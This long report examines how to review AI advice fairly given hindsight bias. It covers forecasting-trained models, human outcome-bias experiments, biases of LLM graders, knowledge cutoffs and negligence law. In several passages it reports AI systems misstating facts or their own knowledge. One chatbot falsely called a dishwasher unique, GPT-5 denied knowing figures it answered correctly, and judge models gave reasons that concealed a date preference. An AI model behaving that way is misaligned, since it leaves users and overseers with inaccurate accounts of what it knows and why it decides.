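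Judging in hindsight also missed some false claims, because customers learned only about the product they had bought. In one example, a chatbot trained this way recommended a $950 dishwasher as the only one with adjustable racks, although a $770 model had them too. The customer got a suitable machine and had no reason to complain. Similarly, parents who follow a chatbot's advice see how their child fares but not what would have happened otherwise.

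### Feedback about facts nobody had

Forecasting experiments score predictions against events that had not yet happened on the forecast date, so nobody could have known the results. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) gave a model news published up to a certain date and asked it for the probability of a later event. A separate model then checked what had happened, and a proper scoring rule set the reward.

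The model still improved after training on 5,120 questions. On 293 new questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, its Brier score fell from 0.247, hardly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, to 0.179. The average gap between its stated probabilities and how often the events happened fell from about 22 percentage points to 10.

This is in a sense a success for judging by outcomes, but no single result had much influence, and the model could not do well on the new questions by memorizing the old results. It presumably learned something about how far to trust different kinds of evidence. The training questions were probably less independent than their number suggests, since the forecasts ran from July 2024 to January 2025 and some must have depended on the American election. They were still far more varied than a million questions about the same 20 guidelines.

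A proper rule does not guarantee good training, however. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a model under five strictly proper rules. In theory, every such rule rewards the same honest probability, but the resulting Brier scores ranged from 0.165 to 0.173. All five improved on the untrained model's score of 0.186. Ye and colleagues found a problem with a common training method that divides the rewards for a group of answers by how widely those rewards vary. That spread depends partly on which outcome occurred, so the division can give some outcomes more weight than others. In their tests, it made the model overconfident while leaving the number of correct predictions about the same.

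The *AlphaBet* experiment also shows how feedback about an unknowable result can improve a model's use of knowable facts. Training reduced the model's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626. This version of the score adds up the errors for every possible answer, so its numbers are higher. To find out why the model improved, the researchers gave the same sets of articles to different models. The articles the trained model found improved other models' forecasts by only 0.011 to 0.016. But when the trained and untrained models read identical articles, the trained one did better by about 0.06. Most of the gain seems to have come from weighing evidence better, and a little from finding better evidence.

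### Grading the work instead of the result

Outcomes can also hide bad reasoning. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined 150 attempts by leading models to answer 30 forecasting questions. Attempts with errors such as overstated evidence or faulty logic predicted the right outcome about as often as attempts without them. With only 30 questions, the study is weak evidence that sound reasoning makes no difference, but it shows that a right or wrong result is a poor guide to the reasoning behind a particular answer.

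They therefore trained a model without showing it any outcomes. Another AI model graded each stage of its work using only what was available at that point, so the training method came close to applying the evidence view. The grader checked, for example, whether the searches addressed what was still unknown and whether the evidence justified each change in the forecast. The model received the lowest possible reward if it invented a fact.

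The trained model had the best Brier scores of the AI systems compared on two sets of real questions, 0.151 and 0.147, against 0.184 and 0.205 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Human forecasters did better on the second set, at 0.134. The main comparison did not include the same model trained on outcomes, so it does not show that grading the work is better than grading results. The method also depends on the grader, and AI graders have biases. But Chai and colleagues used outcomes sensibly, to check whether the grading had produced better forecasts overall and not to decide whether each piece of reasoning was good.

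That division of labour would suit medical guidance, where outcomes arrive slowly. The American academy took more than seven years to withdraw its peanut advice, and a developer can't wait that long to train a chatbot. The developer could use old cases instead, giving the model only the studies available in 2005 and asking how likely the advice was to stand. But a current model has almost certainly been trained on text about LEAP, so it may reproduce the answer from that text.

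Restricting the chatbot's searches by date would not fully solve this. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and asked for pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only after the pandemic began. A more practical test would use medical trials whose results are not yet out. The chatbot could estimate whether each trial will support current advice, and the developer could score its estimates when the results appear. Many trials finish every year, and their results are more independent of each other than a million answers about one guideline.

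## Whether reviewers can set aside what they now know

Most reviews of AI advice begin because somebody already knows that the advice went wrong. A reviewer who judges the advice by the evidence available when it was given has to set that knowledge aside. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether people can do this and found that they mostly can't, and that warning them about hindsight bias makes little difference. Hiding the outcome from reviewers works better, but this is hard when the reviewer is a language model that learned the outcome in training.

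### Hindsight bias in the laboratory

The classic experiments are in Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper. Students read a 150-word account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated the probability of each of four possible endings. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a sentence stating how the war had ended, with a different ending for each group.

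Students who read no ending gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. False endings had a similar effect. Students who read no ending gave a Gurkha victory 21.3%, while those who read that the Gurkhas had won gave it 38.4%. Fischhoff repeated the test with other groups and three other events. In all 24 comparisons, people gave an ending a higher probability if they believed it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

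The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The account said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", and students who believed that the British had won thought this mattered a good deal more than students who believed that the Gurkhas had won did. In the same way, a reviewer who knows about the LEAP trial can give too much weight to the British and Israeli peanut figures from 2008.

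Raising the estimate can be reasonable because, as Fischhoff acknowledged, the Gurkhas' victory is evidence of how strong they were. He therefore told another group the ending and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still overestimated how likely they would have thought it. In a third experiment, people who knew the ending overestimated how likely it had seemed to others who did not. A reviewer of old advice has to do something close to these two tasks, and having learned about the war from its outcome doesn't justify errors in either.

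Many later studies found the same bias. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 of them and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than a randomly chosen person who doesn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. The effect on any one reviewer is modest, but it pushes all the reviewers in the same direction, so averaging the opinions of a large panel will not remove it.

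One recent experiment is more encouraging. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew an outcome began by judging its probability in hindsight, and gave it 58.85% on average. When they then judged it in foresight, they gave it 49.22% on average, about the same as people who made the foresight judgement first. Giving both answers may have helped them notice the difference between the questions, a chance Fischhoff's students didn't have.

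### The same decision with a different ending

Outcome bias, unlike hindsight bias, can distort a verdict even when the reviewer knows the exact probabilities. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described a 55-year-old man with heart pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His doctor decided to operate. Twenty students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

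The students saw both versions, separated by other cases, and many said they remembered their first rating and repeated it. This probably made the effect look smaller than it was. A replication with 692 people, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), showed different endings to different people. The gap between ratings of decisions that turned out well and those that turned out badly ranged from 0.77 to 1.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original study.

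Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, yet the seven gave higher ratings to decisions that had turned out well. Four of the eight were confident they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated the successful decisions higher. A reviewer's assurance that the result did not influence them is therefore very weak evidence that it didn't.

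People may suspect that a doctor whose patient died missed something. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey ran another experiment in which a fair roulette wheel decided the result. A man could take $200 or gamble on an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The spin affected their ratings even when he took the $200. They rated that choice at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

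Knowing the outcome also affects experts' judgments. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, took 21 real cases in which an anaesthetic had harmed a patient. For each case, they wrote a second version that changed only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They asked 112 practising anaesthetists, who did not know the purpose of the study, to rate the care. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was changed to a temporary one.

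Some of that shift may have been reasonable. The anaesthetists had only a written summary of each case, and a severe injury could be a sign of carelessness that the summary left out. But both versions of each case described the same care, and the injury in one of them was made up. A hospital that relied on such reviews would discipline doctors partly for how badly their patients happened to fare.

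Courts face a similar problem when they judge whether a precaution was worth taking. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. They told the others that the city had gone without it and that a flood had followed, and asked whether the city had been negligent. Both groups had the same background evidence. Of those deciding beforehand, 24% thought the risk justified the precaution, while 57% of those who knew about the flood thought the city was negligent. In *Roe v Minister of Health*, judges had to ignore seven years of later knowledge, and this experiment suggests that ordinary jurors would often have failed to do so.

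### What helps and what doesn't

Kamin and Rachlinski also had a third group read instructions from the judge that cautioned them against second-guessing the city and asked them to think of other ways events could have gone. This group was about as likely to find the city negligent as the jurors who had no warning.

Giving reviewers a specific task can reduce hindsight bias more than warning them about it. For *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias* (1988), Arkes, Faust and colleagues gave neuropsychologists a case history and asked for the probability of each possible diagnosis. Some already knew the correct one. The bias was smaller among those who had to write down a reason why each diagnosis might have been right. This task makes people look for evidence supporting the other diagnoses, whereas people who are only warned must decide for themselves how to be fair.

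But asking for too many alternatives can backfire. *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) found that people who had to list ten ways an event could have turned out differently became more convinced that the actual outcome was inevitable. Thinking of ten is hard, and people seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that there were few real alternatives. Asking for one or two good alternatives is safer.

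Hospital reviewers sometimes use a related method. Credentialing Resource Center's *Reduce outcome bias through focused reviewer questions* recommends that whoever screens a case give the reviewer specific questions about the patient's care, not the result. This is sensible, but it is a trade publication's advice and not an experimental finding. Badly chosen questions could also give the outcome away. For example, a reviewer asked "Should the doctor have ordered a liver test?" could guess that the patient turned out to have a liver problem.

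The most reliable remedy is not to tell reviewers the outcome. This can be difficult because investigators often want to find out why something went wrong, which requires knowing what went wrong. Henriksen and Kaplan, in *Hindsight bias, outcome knowledge and adaptive learning*, warn that an investigation anchored to the outcome can miss why people's actions made sense to them at the time. One solution is to have investigators who know the outcome look for causes, and reviewers who don't know it judge whether the advice was reasonable.

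### Do AI reviewers do better?

Developers already use language models to grade other models' answers. It would help if the grading model could ignore an outcome when asked, but few researchers have tested this directly, and the clearest test had poor results.

Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*, asked GPT-4 to play 500 clinicians and gave each one two versions of the same cases. The two versions of the hindsight case differed only in whether the patient did well. Petrova (2025) reported in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* that GPT-4 rated the treatment inappropriate 85% of the time after a bad result and never after a good one. This is outcome bias in this report's terms, and the shift is much larger than the one among Caplan's anaesthetists.

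One model played all 500 clinicians, so they are not like 500 independent reviewers, and the single case they judged could be unusual. GPT-4 is also several generations old. No published test of this kind seems to cover the strongest models of late 2026, which may do much better. A broader study, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), tested 20 models for 30 biases, including hindsight bias, and found each bias in at least some of the models.

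*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists known biases of AI graders, including a tendency to overlook faulty reasoning if the final answer is correct. A grader with this bias would give full marks to a chatbot that, in 2005, recommended giving babies peanuts early on a hunch.

Graders can also prefer an answer just because it seems recent. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, gave two models 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and falsely dated each answer 1950 or 2025. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it had the newer date and 42% of the time when it had the older one. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 58% and 42%. Both models explained their choices in terms of qualities like clarity and completeness, and never mentioned the dates.

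Preferring the newer answer is sometimes reasonable. If all I know about two answers to a medical question is that one dates from 1950, I should choose the other. But the graders could read both answers in full, and a model reviewing old advice must not favor an answer because it is newer. The models gave other reasons for their choices, so a developer who read those reasons would not discover this preference.

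Earlier verdicts can also influence a grader. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. When the prompt included a random low score, presented as the result of an earlier evaluation, seven of the eight models gave lower scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by 0.71 points on average and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while the smallest shifts were close to zero. Where the researchers tested remedies, neither a warning to disregard the earlier score nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the overall effect. An AI reviewer should therefore not see what previous reviewers decided.

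A model has one advantage over a person because a developer can delete the outcome from the file and give the case to a fresh copy. Christian and Mazor (2026) studied this approach in *Self-blinding and counterfactual self-simulation mitigate biases and sycophancy in large language models*. But deleting the outcome removes it only from the file, and if the model learned LEAP's result in training, every fresh copy retains it.

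### Telling a model what day it is

An instruction such as "Assume that today is 1 March 2010 and answer as you would on that date" changes how a model describes its knowledge much more than which knowledge it uses.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested this with 2,226 American financial facts, such as monthly inflation figures and share prices. They asked models to predict each figure and say whether they already knew it. They then asked again, telling the models to answer as if it were the end of the previous month. A model with no knowledge of the figures would be right roughly 27% of the time.

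| Model | Claimed to know, no date given | Claimed to know, past date given | Correct, no date given | Correct, past date given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 1% | 76% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 4% | 43% | 44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63% | 0% | 41% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% | 46% | 44% | 43% |

When given a past date, GPT-5 almost stopped claiming to know the figures but got just as many right. For example, it denied knowing Intel's closing share price for January 2021 and then "predicted" $55.51, which was correct. On figures from after its training data ended, its accuracy with a past date was only 39%, so it was not forecasting the earlier ones from general knowledge.

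These were multiple-choice questions about exact numbers, and later knowledge may leak into medical judgements differently. It could easily leak more, because it can influence an answer without appearing in it. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) included questions of this kind, where an event after the chosen date affects the answer but is not mentioned. With a simple instruction to ignore later knowledge, three models gave the answer that fitted the date between 39% and 62% of the time.

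Asking the models to reason step by step did not help, and it cut GPT-4o's success rate from 51% to 25%. Asai and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning brings up more facts from after the date. Success rates rose to between 59% and 70% when the models first restated their date limit in a sentence and then recalled a few relevant facts with their years, but they still failed at least three times in ten. Even when their answers fitted the date, the models may still have been drawing on what they knew from after it.

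This kind of leakage is worse for a reviewer than an obvious mistake. A model asked in 2026 how promising early peanut feeding looked in 2010 could write a careful summary of the older studies, cite nothing later than 2009, and still put the probability too high because of LEAP.

### Models that never read the later text

A more thorough approach is to train a model only on text from before a certain date. TiMaGPT, ChronoGPT and DatedGPT are families of such models, with versions for different cutoff years. The Ranke-4B models, which a group of historians and economists announced in late 2025, have much earlier cutoffs, between 1913 and 1946.

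If the dates of the training text are right, these models can't draw on later knowledge. But the ones available for recent years contain very little knowledge of any kind. Qian and colleagues tested eleven versions with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The models answered 25% to 30% of the financial questions correctly, about what guessing would achieve, both before and after their cutoffs. A model that can't give the inflation rate from its own training period is unlikely to weigh two studies of infant allergy well.

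Larger models would help, but a developer would have to train one from scratch for each date, and earlier dates leave less text to train on. The text also needs reliable dates. A web page first published in 2009 may contain a paragraph that someone added in 2016, and one such paragraph about peanuts could spoil the test.

Developers can review more recent answers more cheaply by using their own older models, whose knowledge already stops at earlier dates. If a guideline changed in June 2026, a capable model whose knowledge ends in 2025 could review an answer from May 2026 without knowing about the change. This is a reason for developers to keep retired models, although even those were trained on too much later material to review a case from 2010. Whoever runs the review would have to give the model the studies published between its cutoff and the date of the answer, and keep it off the open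 web. Qian and colleagues recommend measuring where a model's knowledge ends instead of trusting the announced cutoff. Llama-3.3-70B's announced cutoff was December 2023, but its accuracy on their questions fell to chance after mid-2021.

### A review procedure

None of these methods is good enough alone, but a reviewer can combine the ones that work.

1. When the system gives an answer, log the date, the exact model version, the full prompt with any hidden instructions from the developer, and a copy of every page the system retrieved. Links are not enough, because pages change.
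2. Have one person prepare the file for the reviewers. The preparer should write down the search terms in advance, search only for sources from on or before the advice date, and include whatever the search returns up to a fixed number. Someone who picks studies by hand will tend to pick the ones that later turned out to matter. Search engines' date filters let later material through, so the preparer also has to check each document.
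3. Give the file to reviewers who don't know about the later revision, or disguise the subject. Mix in old answers on subjects where the guidance never changed. Otherwise reviewers will guess that every answer they see went wrong.
4. Ask reviewers how probable the claim behind the answer was, and for one reason why each alternative might have been true. Only then ask for a verdict, using specific questions about what the answer included, left out and overstated.
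5. Compare the answer with what other advisers were telling people at the time.
6. Reveal the outcome after the reviewers have submitted their ratings, and record any changes of mind separately.

Baron and Hershey explain that when a judge can't see what a decision-maker knew, a bad result is fair evidence that the decision was careless. A complete log removes most of this justification for using the outcome, because the reviewer can see what information the system had.

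An organization can also check its own reviewers with Caplan's design, giving half of them a version of the file with a good outcome and half a version with a bad one. If the two groups' verdicts differ, the reviewers are not judging the advice alone. All this is too much work for every answer a chatbot gives, but feasible for disputed cases and a random sample of the rest.

### Reviewing the 2010 peanut answer

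Suppose that in March 2010 an adviser told the parents of a high-risk baby not to give the child peanuts until age three, saying that waiting lowers the risk of allergy. No chatbot could have had this conversation then, but the review would work the same way for a person or a machine.

The file would contain the American academy's statements of 2000 and 2008, the European committee's 2008 statement, the comparison of British and Israeli children, and the public record of the LEAP trial, which was still running. It would leave out the food allergy guidelines from a panel sponsored by the US National Institutes of Health, because they were published in December 2010, nine months after the advice was given. Those guidelines found too little evidence for delaying allergenic foods.

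Finding reviewers would be the hardest part, since almost every pediatrician now knows about LEAP. The preparer could replace "peanut" with "food X", change the names of the countries and give the file to doctors in other fields or to statisticians. Some might still recognize the case, so the preparer should ask all reviewers afterwards whether they did and exclude the ratings of those who say yes. These changes probably wouldn't prevent an AI model trained on text about LEAP from identifying the case.

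The reviewers would then estimate the chances that waiting lowers the risk, makes little difference or raises it. People who don't know the trial's result might, for example, put these at 15%, 50% and 35%, while people who do know it might say 3%, 7% and 90%. Both groups would fault the answer, because it stated as fact something that neither thought likely. The reviewers could tell from the log whether the adviser had failed to find the academy's 2008 report or had found it and ignored it.

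The groups would probably disagree about a second charge, that the adviser should have told the parents to start peanut early. In early 2010 the LEAP trial had not yet reported, and most other advisers were not recommending early peanut either, so the reviewers who didn't know about LEAP would be right to reject the charge. To those who did know, this would look like the more serious failure, and they might also dismiss as evasive the honest answer that nobody yet knew the best age to start.

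## What an AI system should be taken to have known

A fact was knowable on a given day only if someone could have found it out, and for an AI answer it is not obvious who that should be. It could be the model with only its training data, the model with the search tools it had, the company that runs it, or a reader with access to all the published literature. The same answer can be excusable by one of these standards and careless by another.

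### One answer about lead

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 an indirect question about whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed any intervention. The model relied on higher American thresholds and did not indicate that its information might be out of date. The EU had settled on 15 micrograms as its limit in February 2024, before Meta released the model that July, and is now phasing it in.

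The American thresholds were old but still in force in the United States, so how we should judge the answer depends largely on who was asking. Suppose a safety officer at a German factory received it in November 2024.

A reviewer who counts only the training data could only partly excuse the omission. Meta gives the model's knowledge cutoff as December 2023, but the European Commission had proposed the new limit in February 2023, so even a model with no search could have mentioned that a stricter rule might be coming.

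If the reviewer also counts search tools, the verdict depends on whether the factory's version had any, because a search should have found a limit that was nine months old. If the reviewer counts what the company should have known, the answer fails with or without search, because a company that sells advice on workplace health in Germany ought to know European lead limits.

Judging an AI system against the whole published literature is an even stricter standard. Suppose a toxicology journal had published a single study in October 2024 that reported kidney damage at 10 micrograms. Hardly any factory doctor would have read it by November, but under this standard the system would be taken to have known about it.

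| What the reviewer counts | Answer omits the EU limit of February 2024 | Answer omits the single study of October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Mostly excusable | Excusable |
| Training data and search tools | Fails if the model could search | Fails if a reasonable search would have found it |
| What the company ought to know | Fails | Probably excusable |
| Whole published literature | Fails | Fails if the study was accessible |

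### Why a cutoff is not a clean line

Developers usually announce a cutoff for training data, but they train models in several stages, and the data for each can end at a different date. After the main body of text, they often add newer or more carefully chosen text, and then examples of good answers.

Training data also covers the last few months before a cutoff thinly. People go on writing about an event for years, so most of the text about recent events does not exist yet when a developer collects its data. Anthropic's documentation therefore gave two dates for Claude Sonnet 4.5, July 2025 for the end of its training data and January 2025 for the point up to which its knowledge was most extensive and reliable. New collections of web pages also contain many old pages, which can move a model's effective cutoff back further.

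Pęzik and colleagues tried to find out when models' knowledge actually ends. They took about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft questions from them, and kept 1,713 questions, about seven a week, that nobody could have answered reliably before the event. They told each model to answer briefly, without speculating, and to say when it did not know. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 2 against the correct ones. The researchers then used a statistical method to look for dates at which the average score dropped abruptly.

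| Model | Cutoff according to the developer | Cutoff according to the model | Dates at which scores dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023 and September 2023 |

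Grok-4's scores match its developer's stated knowledge cutoff well. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Some of the decline reflects more frequent refusals to answer, which rose from 29% of questions in the first period to 47% in the second. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the developer's stated cutoff is ten months later than the measured one, and the cutoff the model gives when asked is two years too early.

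Pęzik and colleagues suggest that a model with two drops may have gone through separate training stages. That may be right for some models, but at least a dozen of those they tested, from nine developers, have a drop in February 2023. It seems unlikely that so many companies ended a training stage in the same month. The questions may have become harder at that point, or the web text that all the companies collect may have become scarcer.

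A model's cutoff can also depend on the subject. Llama 3.3's scores on these news questions did not collapse until September 2023, but Qian and colleagues found that the same model did no better than chance on exact financial figures from after mid-2021. Neither date is much help in estimating when its knowledge of lead limits or infant feeding runs out. To find that out, a developer has to test the model on dated medical questions.

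### What models claim to know

Asking a model what it knows is a poor substitute for testing it. Qian and colleagues compared the two. They first gave each model a list of possible values for a past financial figure and asked it to pick the right one. Separately, they offered the same values with each listed twice, once labelled as something the model knew and once as a guess.

GPT-5 claimed to know 38% of the figures. It picked the right value for 95% of those it claimed to know, but also for 61% of those it denied knowing. Part of this 34-point gap arises because GPT-5 denied knowing almost all the figures from after its training ended, and its accuracy on those was low. Comparing figures from the same period narrows the gap to 18 percentage points. Within the period its training covered, GPT-5 picked the right value for 75% of the figures it denied knowing.

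GPT-4o's denials were more informative. It was right about 83% of the facts it claimed to know and 34% of those it denied knowing, close to the 27% expected from guessing. Llama 3.3 had the opposite fault to GPT-5. It kept claiming knowledge until early 2023, nearly two years after its accuracy had fallen to chance.

A reviewer cannot treat "I am not aware of any newer guidance" as evidence that the newer guidance was missing from the training data, because the model might have produced it in reply to a different question. This is true even if we read GPT-5's results charitably. The model is right 95% of the time when it says it knows something, and would be right 61% of the time when it says it doesn't, which is consistent with using "know" to mean being nearly certain. Picking a share price from a short list is also easier than producing it unprompted.

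### Dates and search rules in deployed systems

A model's stored numbers do not show how long ago it was trained. The software around a chatbot therefore usually puts the current date in the system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the user's first message. OpenAI's August 2025 documentation for its gpt-oss models sets out a standard opening message that contains the knowledge cutoff and the current date.

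Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps. The September 2025 prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the current date and the model's January 2025 knowledge cutoff, and told the model to answer as a well-informed person from that January would if talking to someone today. It also told Claude to give the latest information it had if a user asked about current events, warn that things might have changed, and mention that the user could turn on web search.

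By early 2026 Anthropic required more of Claude in its prompts, instructing it to search, without asking permission, for anything that could have changed since its cutoff, and to take particular care over deaths, elections and who currently holds a position. When OpenAI introduced search in ChatGPT in October 2024, it said that ChatGPT would decide whether to search based on the question, and that users could also start a search themselves. Both companies have since released newer models, and their rules may have changed.

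Rules like these work best for questions that are plainly about the present, such as who a country's prime minister is. But a question about lead in workers' blood looks like toxicology, and nothing in its wording suggests that the answer changed last winter. Pęzik and colleagues warn that even models with search may fail to recognize questions like this, or may retrieve incomplete results.

The published Claude prompts also apply only to Anthropic's own apps. A clinic that builds an assistant on the same model has to supply the date, switch on search and write its own rules for using it. If the clinic doesn't do this, the model may answer as though its training data were up to date.

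If reviewers judge a system only by what it could have known with the tools it had, a company could improve its record by removing the search tool, because the model would then be expected to know less. A reviewer who takes the tools into account therefore also has to ask whether the company should have provided better ones.

### What a company ought to have found out

Negligence law has long treated people who did not look for information as knowing what they ought to have found out. Lawyers call this constructive knowledge. Deciding how much someone ought to find out is harder, and English judges have mostly worked it out in cases about doctors and factories.

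In *Crawford v Board of Governors of Charing Cross Hospital* (1953), an anaesthetist kept a patient's arm in one position during an operation, which damaged the nerves and paralysed the arm. An article in *The Lancet* had warned of this danger six months earlier, but the anaesthetist had not read it. The Court of Appeal found that he was not negligent. Lord Justice Denning thought it too great a burden to expect a doctor to read every article in the medical press.

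Denning's other reason matters more for AI. He said that doctors need not act at once on whatever a contributor to a journal suggests, but that a recommendation can become "so well proved and so well known and so well accepted" that they should adopt it. Missing one article was excusable, though ignoring a series of warnings might not have been.

*Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968) put more weight on keeping up with new knowledge. A factory worker died of cancer of the scrotum after mineral oil had soaked his clothes every day for years. Mr Justice Swanwick held that when knowledge of a risk is developing, an employer must "keep reasonably abreast of it and not be too slow to apply it". An employer who knows more than most about a risk may also have to take more precautions. But the company already knew of the cancer risk and had not warned its workers, so the judge did not have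 to decide how hard an employer unaware of a risk should look for it.

In *Thompson v Smiths Shiprepairers (North Shields) Ltd* (1984), a case about deafness among shipyard workers, Mr Justice Mustill accepted that an employer can be at fault for showing no initiative in finding things out. But he added that courts should be slow to blame an employer for "not ploughing a lone furrow".

The UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited and others* (2011), a case about noise in knitting factories, shows how much a company's own knowledge can matter. A 1972 government code had recommended a limit of 90 decibels, and the majority held that an average employer could rely on it until the late 1980s. The majority allowed two more years to introduce protection, so such employers could be liable only from January 1990. But two companies that had understood the danger below 90 decibels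 by the start of 1983 were potentially liable from 1985. Two of the five judges dissented and would have held all the employers liable from the late 1970s.

By the same reasoning, a large developer with medical staff and thousands of user complaints could be negligent for an answer that would be excusable from a small charity running the same model. This seems fair to users, who can reasonably expect more from the developer. But a company that studies its model's mistakes also acquires knowledge that can count against it. The duty to keep abreast of new knowledge reduces the advantage of staying ignorant, though in *Baker* the less-informed employers still became liable five years later than the better-informed ones.

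A chatbot company should get less than two years to act, however. The knitting companies had to introduce hearing protection for whole workforces. Retraining a model can take months, but within days a company can add a correction to the system prompt or a new guideline to the pages its model searches.

The law also has a useful test for judging someone who did not look for information. The Court of Appeal's *White v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care* (2024) concerned Thomas White, a laboratory technician at a Liverpool hospital from about 1949 to 1960, where staff put asbestos mats under Bunsen burners. White died in 2020 of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. The court held that the hospital should be judged by the standard of a well-informed employer of the time, and not by "omniscient hindsight".

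There was no evidence that the hospital had taken any precautions or asked for advice. But White's exposure was at most 12 minutes a day, and an expert in the 1950s would have called that trivial. Since asking would have changed nothing, his family lost the case.

By this standard, a chatbot's failure to search makes its answer careless only if a search that day would have led to a better one. A search in November 2024 would have improved the answer about lead by finding the final decision on the new limit, but a search that January would have found only a provisional agreement. A developer would want to fix a model that failed to search in either month, but only the November user could complain that the answer missed the final decision.

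### When reading costs almost nothing

The new European directive holds manufacturers to the most advanced accessible knowledge. The European Court of Justice had read the 1985 rules in much the same way in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), and counted knowledge from outside the manufacturer's own industry. It did not define "accessible" and left national courts to resolve the difficulties.

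Giuseppe Tesauro, the Advocate General who advised the court, thought a manufacturer could be expected to know of an American study in an international English-language journal. He did not expect it to know of similar research that an academic in Manchuria published in Chinese, in a local journal that never left the region. A language model can read Chinese, so the language is now a weak reason for not knowing of the research. But if nobody has put the journal online, the model has no more access to it than the manufacturer had in 1997.

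Reading has also become very cheap. Medical databases add more than a million papers a year. A doctor who spent one minute on each abstract would need over 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. If each abstract takes 400 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a million tokens cost $1, a model could read a million abstracts for $400.

Denning's first reason in *Crawford* therefore doesn't apply, at least to a company that gives medical advice to millions of people. Such a company could hardly defend itself by saying that its competitors don't monitor the literature either, since the tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper* made a similar argument about radios, which cost far more than a search, and lost.

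Denning's other reason still applies to AI systems. Many early findings turn out to be wrong, and a chatbot that changed its advice with every new paper would be a worse adviser than one that waited. The problem is larger for a system that can easily read everything published, because it comes across all the false alarms as well as the real ones.

How a system should respond to a new paper depends on the strength of the evidence and the downsides of the precaution. If software had shown the anaesthetist the *Lancet* article, he would have had little reason not to move the patient's arm, even if the article later proved mistaken. A chatbot that told patients to stop taking a heart drug because of one equally weak article could kill some of them. Often the system should mention the new study, explain how weak it is and leave the main advice unchanged. The company would then be at fault if it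 didn't know about the study, even though it had good reason not to follow it.

### Whether doctors have to know more too

If reading the literature takes little effort, human professionals could also be held to a higher standard. New methods have raised the standard before. *Must Keep up with the Times* (1885) describes a German doctor who despised antiseptic dressings and treated a servant's chest wound the old way. The servant died of blood poisoning. A court held the doctor liable, reasoning that practitioners must keep up with scientific progress.

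Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that English negligence law imposes no general duty on doctors to defer to a diagnostic system that is more accurate than the average doctor. A system's average accuracy doesn't establish that it is right about a particular patient or better than a particular doctor. The system may also be less accurate for patients its training data underrepresents, such as those with rare conditions.

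Berz thinks a duty could arise for a particular tool, but only if regulators approved it and a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which issues guidance for the English health service, recommended it. The doctor would also have to be able to understand, in clinical terms, why the tool gave its result. A doctor who then ignored the tool would need a better reason than "mere unease". Over time, using such tools could become part of ordinary competence. But she warns that following a system blindly, against other clinical signs, could itself be negligent.

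Her article is about systems that analyse scans and patient data, and explicitly excludes generative models such as chatbots. Her objections seem weaker when a doctor uses a chatbot only to look things up, because the doctor can read the articles it finds but can't easily check a tumour risk score. Courts might therefore expect doctors to search with AI well before expecting them to defer to it. An anaesthetist who missed the *Lancet* article today would have a weaker excuse than in 1953, unless he had searched with an AI tool and it had failed to find the article.

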